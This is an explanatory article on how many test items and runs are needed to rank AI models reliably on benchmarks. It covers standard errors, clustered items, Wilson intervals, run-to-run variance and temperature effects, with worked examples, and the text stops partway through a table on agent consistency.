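# How Many Test Items It Takes to Rank AI Models Reliably

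## What a benchmark score estimates

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and independent testers give the same set to many models, average each model's marks, and rank the models by their averages, often on a public leaderboard. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, while the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US contest for strong high-school students that is also used to test language models, has 30 a year.

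Suppose two models each answer the 30 AIME problems once. Model A gets 18 right (60%) and model B gets 20 (66.7%), so B ranks higher. Gaps of this size are common. Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, tested 48 models with publicly available weights on AIME 2026, and the models' scores included 18, 19, 21 and 22. Another 36 models scored between 26 and 29, so three quarters of the models shared four possible scores.

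Some of the resulting order looks odd. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) solved 18 of the 30 problems, while a model from the same family with 14 billion solved 21. Yet the larger model scores well above the smaller one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, at 143.8 against 138.2. The smaller model may be better at contest problems, but the test settings or luck could also explain the three-problem difference. The two counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

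The same doubt applies to A and B. B gave two more correct answers, but it is the better model only if it would still lead if both models tried the problems again, and if the contest's organisers had written 30 different problems.

### Score, true score and standard error

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, scored on its own. Each AIME problem, for example, is an item worth 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. A run is one pass of a model over the items, giving one answer per item, and the score is the average mark. The true score is the average the model would get over all the items anyone could have written and over endless runs. Nobody can observe the true score, but a benchmark score estimates it, much as a poll of a thousand voters estimates what the whole electorate thinks. Miller (2024) builds a statistical treatment of language-model tests on this idea in *Adding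 Error Bars to Evals*, modeling the items as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite population of questions.

Suppose A's true score is 60%, so it gets 18 of 30 items right on average. On five different sets of 30 similar items, it might get 20, 14, 18, 22 and 16 right. The distances from 18 are 2, 4, 0, 4 and 2. The variance is the average of the squared distances, (4 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 4) / 5 = 8. Its square root, about 2.8 items or 9 percentage points, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true score due to chance. The five counts are invented, but their spread is realistic, since the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.7 items.

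B's lead of two items is smaller than the standard error of A's score alone. If two models both had a true score of 60%, and each answered its own set of 30 items once, their scores would differ by at least two items about 70% of the time. Such gaps are less frequent when both models answer the same items, as they do in benchmarks, but they are still common.

The size of a gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many items were used to measure it. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 items, and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. Only the smaller gap is statistically significant. On MATH, Miller's 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that would capture the true gap in 95% of repetitions) runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points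 in Galleon's favour. On HumanEval, it runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 point ahead, so the data are compatible with either model being better.

### Two sources of chance

One source of chance in a benchmark score is the choice of items. A different set of items of the same kind might have suited A better than B, and the error this causes is called item sampling error. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) breaks down AIME results by year from 1983 to 2025 and shows large differences between years. Not all of that variation is item sampling error, since the exam's difficulty may have changed and the older problems are more likely to have been in the models' training data.

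The other source is the model itself. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next, which produces run-to-run variance. The research group Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored 69% on a small group of contest problems with the same difficulty rating, even though it solved each one at least once in four attempts. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points out that differences in hardware and grading can add to this variance.

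### Three claims in one ranking

A reader who sees B above A may take the ranking to support any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that B is better on these exact items, meaning that B would average more correct answers if both models answered the same 30 problems many times. Luck in the choice of items does not matter because the claim covers only these items, so enough repeated runs will settle it.

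A broader claim is that B is better on items of this kind, which means that B has the higher true score. Both sources of chance affect this claim, and extra runs reduce only one of them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items similar to those in the set "generalized accuracy".

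The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change how two models compare. NIST evaluated 22 models, and *New Report*, its announcement of the work, shows wider uncertainty for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly (by more than chance would readily produce) on the exact questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not on questions of that kind in general.

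How much the distinction matters depends on the benchmark. NIST compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%: solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each question more consistently on the tables task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore improve a ranking more on the logic task, while extra questions would improve it more on the tables task.

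*KACE* (2026) describes a method for preparing the material in a model's prompt and tests it on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with three runs for each method compared. The new method scored higher than every alternative, by 1.1 to 7.8 points. The paper claims this ordering but does not claim statistical significance, on the grounds that 30 problems are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few problems.

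Treating a benchmark score as an estimate of performance on items of this kind assumes that the items were drawn at random, and they rarely are. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from datasets that happened to be at hand. Deliberately balancing topics may produce tests that vary less than randomly sampled ones, but a convenient dataset may be skewed in ways that the standard error doesn't reflect. Although the population it assumes is partly fictional, the standard error is still the best available starting point.

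The broadest claim, and probably the one most readers take away, is that B is better at the capability in the benchmark's name, such as mathematics or reasoning. For mathematics, this requires both that B would beat A on an unlimited supply of AIME problems and that AIME problems are a good measure of mathematics. Test theorists call the second requirement construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They use AIME as an example. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

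Performance on a contest can differ widely from performance in the subject as a whole. In spring 2025, the three leading models in *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, scored between 87.5% and 91.7% on that year's AIME, which asks only for final answers. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where human graders mark full proofs, all three scored below 25% and ranked in the reverse order. The reversal may well be due to chance, since the Olympiad has only six problems and the models' scores were close together on both tests. The drop of more than 60 points is much too large to be due to chance, and adding hundreds of AIME problems would not have revealed it.

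Reliability is, roughly, how consistently a benchmark would rank the same models with new items of the same kind and new runs. Validity, which is separate, is whether the items measure the right thing. A spelling test of 10,000 words would rank students very reliably but would still be a poor guide to how well they write. Statistics about item counts can support claims about a benchmark's exact items and about items of the same kind, but they cannot establish validity, and flawed items can spoil a benchmark of any length.

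The number of test items can't establish that a benchmark is valid, and scholars disagree about what evidence can. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes one account, in which a test is valid if its results correlate with measurements of other traits as a theory predicts. A rival account, which goes back to the psychologist Samuel Messick in 1989, bases validity on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its interpretation and use. Yet researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes.

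### What depends on the rankings

These distinctions matter because companies and researchers rely on benchmark scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that AI companies promote new models with their scores on coding benchmarks, and that other companies use those scores to decide which tools to buy. In research, credit for a new method depends largely on beating the best previous result on a relevant benchmark, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Chief executives also quote their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders, according to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

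Benchmark results have at times changed the direction of the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a US defence agency's 1987 speech-recognition benchmark showed that the AI systems of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network's large win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, helped end that shortage.

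Benchmark scores are often put to these uses without a measure of uncertainty. Miller notes that researchers usually print the highest score in bold, without necessarily testing whether the lead is more than noise. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

There is a serious case that rankings hold up anyway. Hardt points out that accuracy seldom carries over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models often does. Popular image classifiers rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. *MathArena* found something similar with much smaller tests. The rankings from AIME and two other answer-only contests, with 30 to 53 problems each, had correlations above 97% with one another, although correlations with a fourth contest were as low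 as 82%.

Those correlations, however, are for models with a wide range of scores. Average scores in *MathArena* ran from about 51% to 88%, and it does not take many problems to distinguish models that far apart. The top three models were within 1.5 points of each other, and each could plausibly have ranked first, second or third. Hardt also warns that the stability of rankings in the image-classification years does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding weak models can change the order at the top.

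The number of items needed for a reliable ranking depends on the models being ranked. To compare two models, a benchmark needs enough items to detect a true gap of a given size, and small gaps need far more items than large ones. To rank a whole group, it needs enough items for the differences in scores to reflect ability more than chance, and that number depends on how widely the models differ in ability.

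To justify calling the top-scoring model the best, a benchmark needs enough items to show that the model is better than every rival. The highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as ability. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard with 98.13%, ahead of two models at 96.88%. Its 1.25-point lead was smaller than the 3.3 points that a single problem is worth in a set of 30.

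## Error from the choice of items

If a benchmark's items are a random draw from a larger population, as Miller assumes, a short formula gives the standard error. Real benchmarks depart from this assumption, which often makes the true error larger than the formula's estimate and occasionally makes it smaller.

### The standard error of a proportion

Let p be a model's true score, written as a fraction, so that a randomly chosen item earns 1 mark with probability p and 0 marks with probability 1 − p. The average mark is then p. A right answer lies 1 − p above this average, and a wrong answer lies p below it. Weighting each squared distance by how often it occurs gives the variance of the mark on one item:

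p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the total mark over n items has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with a true score of 60% on 30 items, the standard error is √(0.24/30) = 0.089, or about 2.7 items. The true score is unknown, so testers use the observed score in its place. If the model answers each item once, the standard error includes run-to-run variance as well as item sampling error, since both affect whether an answer is right.

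When a benchmark awards partial credit, the standard error is found by dividing the variance of the marks by n and taking the square root. The technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for proportions even for partial-credit scores. Miller points out that this tends to make the intervals too wide, because partial marks lie closer to the average than marks of 0 and 1.

With enough items, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score. This distance is the 95% margin.

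| Items | 95% margin at 50% accuracy | 95% margin at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 points | ±15.5 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±8.5 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±3.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.7 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.2 points |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. At 50% accuracy, going from 30 items to 120 cuts the margin from 17.9 points to 8.9, and cutting it to a tenth would take 3,000 items. Added items therefore help more when the benchmark is small. Adding 70 items to a 30-item benchmark cuts the margin by 8.1 points, while adding 4,000 to a 1,000-item benchmark cuts it by only 1.7.

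Accuracy has a milder effect on the margin. The margin is widest at 50% accuracy, where p(1 − p) peaks, and at 90% accuracy it is 60% of that width. All these figures are for one model's score, and the margin on a gap between two models needs a separate calculation.

### Items that share a source

The derivation added variances, which is correct only if the items are independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong.

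As an extreme case, suppose a benchmark has 100 items, five on each of 20 passages, and a model gets either all five right or all five wrong on each passage. The benchmark then gives only 20 independent results. At 50% accuracy, the margin is 21.9 points, compared with 9.8 for 100 independent items.

Most real clusters (groups of items with a common source) are less extreme. Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences that measures the overlap from the marks:

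clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different items from the same cluster, and s̄ is the average mark. The sum covers all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If the model tends to do well on some clusters and badly on others, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel out when marks within a cluster are unrelated, which leaves a standard error close to SE.

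Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks: DROP, RACE-H and MGSM. RACE-H has reading questions from school English exams, and MGSM has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, dividing the item count by the square of the ratio of the larger standard error to the smaller gives an effective item count. DROP has 9,622 items and a ratio of 3.05, so its effective item count is 9,622 / 3.05², or about 1,030.

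| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many items as DROP, but its effective count is nearly three times as large, so it measures a score more precisely.

A simpler rule from survey statistics is useful for planning a benchmark. If each source supplies m items, and ρ is the correlation between marks on items from the same source, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. MGSM's ratio of 1.88 implies a ρ of about 0.28. At that value, translating the 250 problems into an eleventh language would add 250 items but only about 13 effective ones, whereas writing 25 new problems in each of the existing ten languages would add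 about 71 effective items for the same 250.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns each grade-school math problem into a template and generates many versions by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the scores varied. The standard error rose from 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates to 3.9 with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in all four cases. With 10 templates, it contained the score on the full pool of problems only 51% of the time.

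The correlation between versions of the same problem was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7 for ten versions of each. By this rule, 100 problems from 10 templates carry as much information as 13 independent problems, and the standard error should grow by a factor of 2.8. Qiu measured a factor of 3.5. The measured increase was larger because the comparison sets used much of a limited pool of templates, so they varied less by chance than the rule assumes. A prediction that allowed for this was within 1% of the measured value.

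Clusters matter less when the items within them have little in common. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation between tasks from the same project is only about 0.04. Even so, Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters because they estimate how much sources differ by comparing the sources in the benchmark, which is hardly possible with only one or two. When Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole projects, those based on two projects contained the full-benchmark score 53% of the time, and those based on one project never did. Intervals widened using the correlation from other systems' published results contained that score 94% to 95% of the time, even with a single project.

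### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

The 1.96 in the margin comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few draws. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that intervals based on this theorem are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, which include many of the specialised tests now used for advanced models. A large benchmark made up of small sub-tasks has the same problem if testers report each sub-task separately.

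The evidence comes from simulations in which the true score is known. The simulations used 100 true scores drawn evenly between 0 and 100%, with 200 sets of results for each score at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, making 80,000 sets in all. Intervals were calculated for each set by several methods. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contained the true score. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula had coverage of 92.5%, so they missed the true score 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Coverage was worse at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed marks thousands of times, also contained the true score less often than they should.

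The formula's failure is easiest to see when a model scores near 100%. If a model solves 29 of 30 problems, or 96.7%, the standard error is √(0.967 × 0.033/30), or 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%, which includes impossible scores. If the model solves all 30, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 30 problems leave no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to real results on the 15 problems of one of the 2025 AIME exams.

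The trouble is that the formula uses the observed score to estimate its own uncertainty. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this by working through the possible true scores and keeping each one that is compatible with the result. A true score of 85% has a standard error of 6.5 points on 30 items, so 95% of results should fall within 12.8 points of it, or below 97.8%. A perfect score is outside that range, which rules out 85%. A true score of 90% has a margin of 10.7 points and stays in. Solving for the limits gives

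(ŝ + z²/2n ± z√(ŝ(1 − ŝ)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where ŝ is the observed score and z is 1.96. For 30 out of 30, the interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. For 29 out of 30, it runs from 83.3% to 99.4%, and for 26 out of 30 from 70.3% to 94.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely. For a perfect score on 30 items, the Bayesian interval is 88.8% to 99.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The older Clopper-Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to give wider intervals than necessary. In simulations with few items grouped into clusters, intervals based on the ordinary or clustered standard error did not have the right coverage, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters did.

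Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated the comparison while developing evalstats, a free software package for analysing small AI tests. One set of trials used simulated models whose true scores took 12 values from 2% to 98%. Another set drew small random subsets of items from large benchmarks and checked whether the intervals contained the score on the whole benchmark.

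| Items | Normal formula, simulated | Normal formula, real data | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The simulated coverage of the normal formula is low partly because seven of the 12 true scores were within 10 points of 0 or 100%. A model with a true score of 98% will solve every item on a 15-item test about 74% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width. On the real data, where such extreme scores were presumably less common, the formula was nearly correct at 100 items. The number of items the formula needs therefore depends on the score. Bowyer and colleagues chose not to name a fixed threshold for much the same reason. Using the Wilson interval,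 which is no harder to calculate, removes the need for one.

Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong items, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and set evalstats to report no statistics with fewer than 15.

### Redrawing the items

All of these methods infer what would happen with other items, but a more direct approach is to write other items and see whether the ranking changes. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) turned 248 of the MGSM problems into templates and generated new versions of each in nine languages. It tested 18 models on the original problems and on versions with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence added.

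Averaged over five fresh versions, 13 of the 18 models ranked differently than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third to seventh and Gemini 2.0 Flash from fifth to ninth, while GPT-OSS 120B rose from tenth to sixth. The top two models kept their places.

Not all of this movement is item sampling error. A random redraw from the same population should raise some scores and lower others, but every model's score fell, by between 6 and 28 points. The irrelevant sentence made the problems harder, the new numbers may have too, and some models may have seen the original problems in training. Changing only the names made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall from third to seventh therefore reflects how well it handles altered problems as much as it reflects chance in the original choice of problems.

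Comparing the fresh versions with one another is a cleaner test, since they were all made the same way. When Xu and colleagues went from three versions of each problem to five, four of the top ten models moved by one place. Going from five to ten caused only one swap, between two models about a tenth of a point apart. The researchers recommend using at least five versions.

That stability applies to new versions of the same 248 problems, and entirely new problems would probably change the ranking more. Five versions of 248 problems make 1,240 items, but they are heavily clustered. If the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu measured on GSM-Symbolic held here, the design effect would be about 4, and the 1,240 items would be equivalent to about 310 independent ones. This is a rough estimate because Qiu's figure comes from one small model working in English.

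### When the items are the whole population

A critic could reject the idea of a larger population. Nobody drew the items at random, the population exists only in the statistician's model, and people may want to know only how models do on this benchmark. On this view the choice of items causes no error, because the items are fixed.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) sets out the case for treating the items as fixed. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between problems are not sampling noise. In Ye's extreme example, a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, so it scores exactly 50% on every run. With 100 problems, the usual formula still gives a margin of error of 9.8 points, which is far too wide for a claim about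 those problems but about right for a claim about new ones.

NIST likewise found that the usual interval is wider than necessary for a benchmark's own questions but valid for similar questions. Treating repeated answers to the same problem as answers to different problems can make the interval too wide for a fixed set of problems and too narrow for new ones. Ye cites a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues of programming tests, in which such an interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

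The objection holds when the claim is only about the listed items. If a model scores 28 out of 30 on a published exam, a report that it passed needs no margin of error for problems the examiners didn't set. A named open problem in mathematics is a clearer case, since a correct proof settles that problem whatever the model might do on others. A company that wants to know how well a model handles a fixed archive of documents also needs no such margin if it tests the model on all of them.

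The choice of items is a source of error when the items stand in for others, as they do in most claims about which model is better at mathematics or programming. One way to tell is to ask whether the claim would still matter if the items were replaced with new ones of the same kind. The AIME's organisers write new problems every year and AI testers move on to them, which suggests that few people care about last year's 30 problems for their own sake. Someone choosing a model for future work also needs results that apply beyond the tested items, because the work will consist of new tasks.

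If a benchmark's n items are a random selection from the N that exist, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 − n/N. A developer who runs 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified to estimate the score on all 500 can therefore reduce the standard error by about 11%. Running all 500 leaves no item sampling error in that score, but plenty remains if the score is used to support a claim about programming in general.

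The lack of random sampling affects how far the formula can be trusted, but it does not make the items a complete population. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals had 99% coverage when every draw kept the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, but only 58% when the mix changed from draw to draw.

Skewed selection can shift the score. When Qiu chose SWE-bench projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on the full benchmark. Choosing more tasks in the same way would have made the estimate more precise but would not have removed this gap.

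Anyone making a claim about a population of items also has to specify the population. In MGSM-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third of 18 models on problems in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, and twelfth on the same problems in English, Chinese, French and Japanese.

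## Variation between runs of the same model

A model's score varies from run to run even when the items stay the same, mostly because randomness is deliberately built into how answers are generated. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest. The model calculates these probabilities from all the text so far, so one different draw early in an answer can change everything after it.

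Hardware adds unintended variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can change with the type of chip and with the other requests a server is handling. These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature 0. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens and diverged at the 94th. One then searched for a particular piece of code, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other looked through the source code more widely and solved the task.

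Agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search, also depend on outside services. A search engine may respond slowly, refuse a request or return different pages. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested agents on research questions. They stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and marked it wrong, so a slow connection could lower an agent's score. They also used a language model as the judge, and such judges are not always consistent.

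### Answer seeds and training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and researchers use the word for two different things. An answer seed controls the draw of tokens when a finished model takes a test. A training seed controls random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, so two training seeds produce two different models.

Testing one model with many answer seeds doesn't show how much scores vary between training seeds. Suppose copies of a model trained by the same method have true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who trains a single copy can estimate the method's average score only to within about 2 points, however many items and runs the test has. Training four copies would halve that error.

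Someone choosing between two released models can ignore training seeds, because both models are already trained. Showing that one training method beats another requires training several models with each method, using different seeds. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success, is known to be sensitive to random seeds. The paper measures only the effect of the seeds used to generate answers.

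### The item part and the run part

Let x be the model's chance of solving a particular item on any one run. Easy items have an x near 1 and hard ones an x near 0, and the average of x over all items is the true score, p. The variance of the mark on a randomly chosen item is p(1 − p), as before, and it splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = (average of x² − p²) + (p − average of x²)

The first bracket is the item part, the variance of x from item to item. The second is the run part, the average over items of x(1 − x), which is the variance of the mark when the model answers the same item again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise.

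Now suppose the model answers each of n items K times, and the tester averages the marks. The K runs are separate draws, so averaging them divides the run part by K. The item part stays the same because x is the same on every run:

variance of the score = (item part + run part / K) / n

More items, by contrast, reduce both parts.

Miller considers a case where x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3. The variance from items is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the variance from runs is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Repeating runs can therefore remove at most two thirds of the total variance.

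| Runs per item | Item part + run part / K | Variance removed | Standard error on 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 33% | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 50% | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 56% | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 1/10 | 60% | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 67% | 2.9 points |

Four runs on 100 items produce 400 answers and give a standard error of 3.5 points. One run on 200 items gives the same standard error with half as many answers.

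On real benchmarks, repetition can help much less than in Miller's example, where unlimited runs would narrow the 95% interval by 42%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts of the variation for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, with five runs per problem at a temperature of 0.3. The average model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems. A problem that a model always solves or always fails adds no variation between runs, so repetition had little to remove. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model. Among the models in the pooled results, the reduction ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Zhou and colleagues caution that repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of middling difficulty.

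### How far scores move

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on three mathematics benchmarks, running each model with 20 random seeds per benchmark. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, scores for the same model differed by up to 15 points between runs. On 40 problems from the AMC, an easier US contest, they differed by up to 13 points. In a larger set of tests with ten runs per model, the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 scores was mostly between 3 and 7 points, or about one to two problems.

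Variation this large can hide whether a new training method works. The developers of OpenRS, three models made by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three models with ten runs each, they averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. None of the differences was statistically significant.

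The same researchers ran models on five computer clusters with different hardware and found AIME 2024 scores up to 8 points apart, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of that gap may be due to chance rather than hardware. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, averages of ten runs have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the highest and lowest of five such averages will typically differ by more than 4 points even if hardware has no effect.

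*ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each combination of model and reasoning strategy 30 times on six benchmarks. The scores overlapped so much that using a single run of each combination could reverse a ranking.

Scores on larger benchmarks vary less between runs, but they still vary by more than many of the improvements that developers report. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the combinations, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

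One of the combinations, the model DeepSWE-preview with the scaffold R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but 15.5% on all five, so its results on many tasks varied between attempts. Its standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that variation between runs accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.23, or roughly half. Repeating runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in this agent's score more than it would for most of the models on the LeetCode problems.

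Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement four times out of five takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers leave out item sampling error, so they apply only to claims about the 500 tasks themselves.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a substitute for repeated runs. Suppose that, on a true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering each item correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, so it gets every item with a chance above 1/2 right and every item with a chance below 1/2 wrong. The variance between runs falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single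 run therefore stays at 1/4, and repeating the run can no longer reduce any of it.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 can also shift the score. Suppose the model's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Its true score at temperature 1 is then 66.7%. Three quarters of the items have a chance above 1/2, so the true score at temperature 0 is 75%. The test then measures the model at a setting its users may never choose.

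When the whole answer is a single token, as in many multiple-choice tests, it is better to use the probability that the model gives to the correct answer as the score. This removes the variation between runs without changing the temperature. The method does not work when a model reasons at length before answering.

In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not make agents consistent. In the SWE-bench study, it did not reduce the standard deviation between runs for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. With the simpler of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point at both. For Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The lower temperature did delay the first difference between runs, from a median of the 5th token to the 56th for DeepSWE-preview,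 but an agent writes thousands of tokens per task.

### Consistency of agents

The share of the total variance that belongs to the item part is called the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = item part / (item part + run part)

The share of the variance that comes from differences between items is the same quantity as the correlation ρ between items that share a source, because repeated answers to one item form a cluster. Repetition can remove at most 1 − ρ of the variance. In Miller's example, ρ is 1/3, so repetition can remove at most 2/3.

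Mustahsan and colleagues measured the correlation for agents on two benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each question. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools and come in three levels of difficulty, while FRAMES questions require information from several documents. The results for two models with web search on GAIA show how much the correlation varies. The run parts are calculated from the published item parts and correlations.

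| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | Item part | Run part | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.56 |
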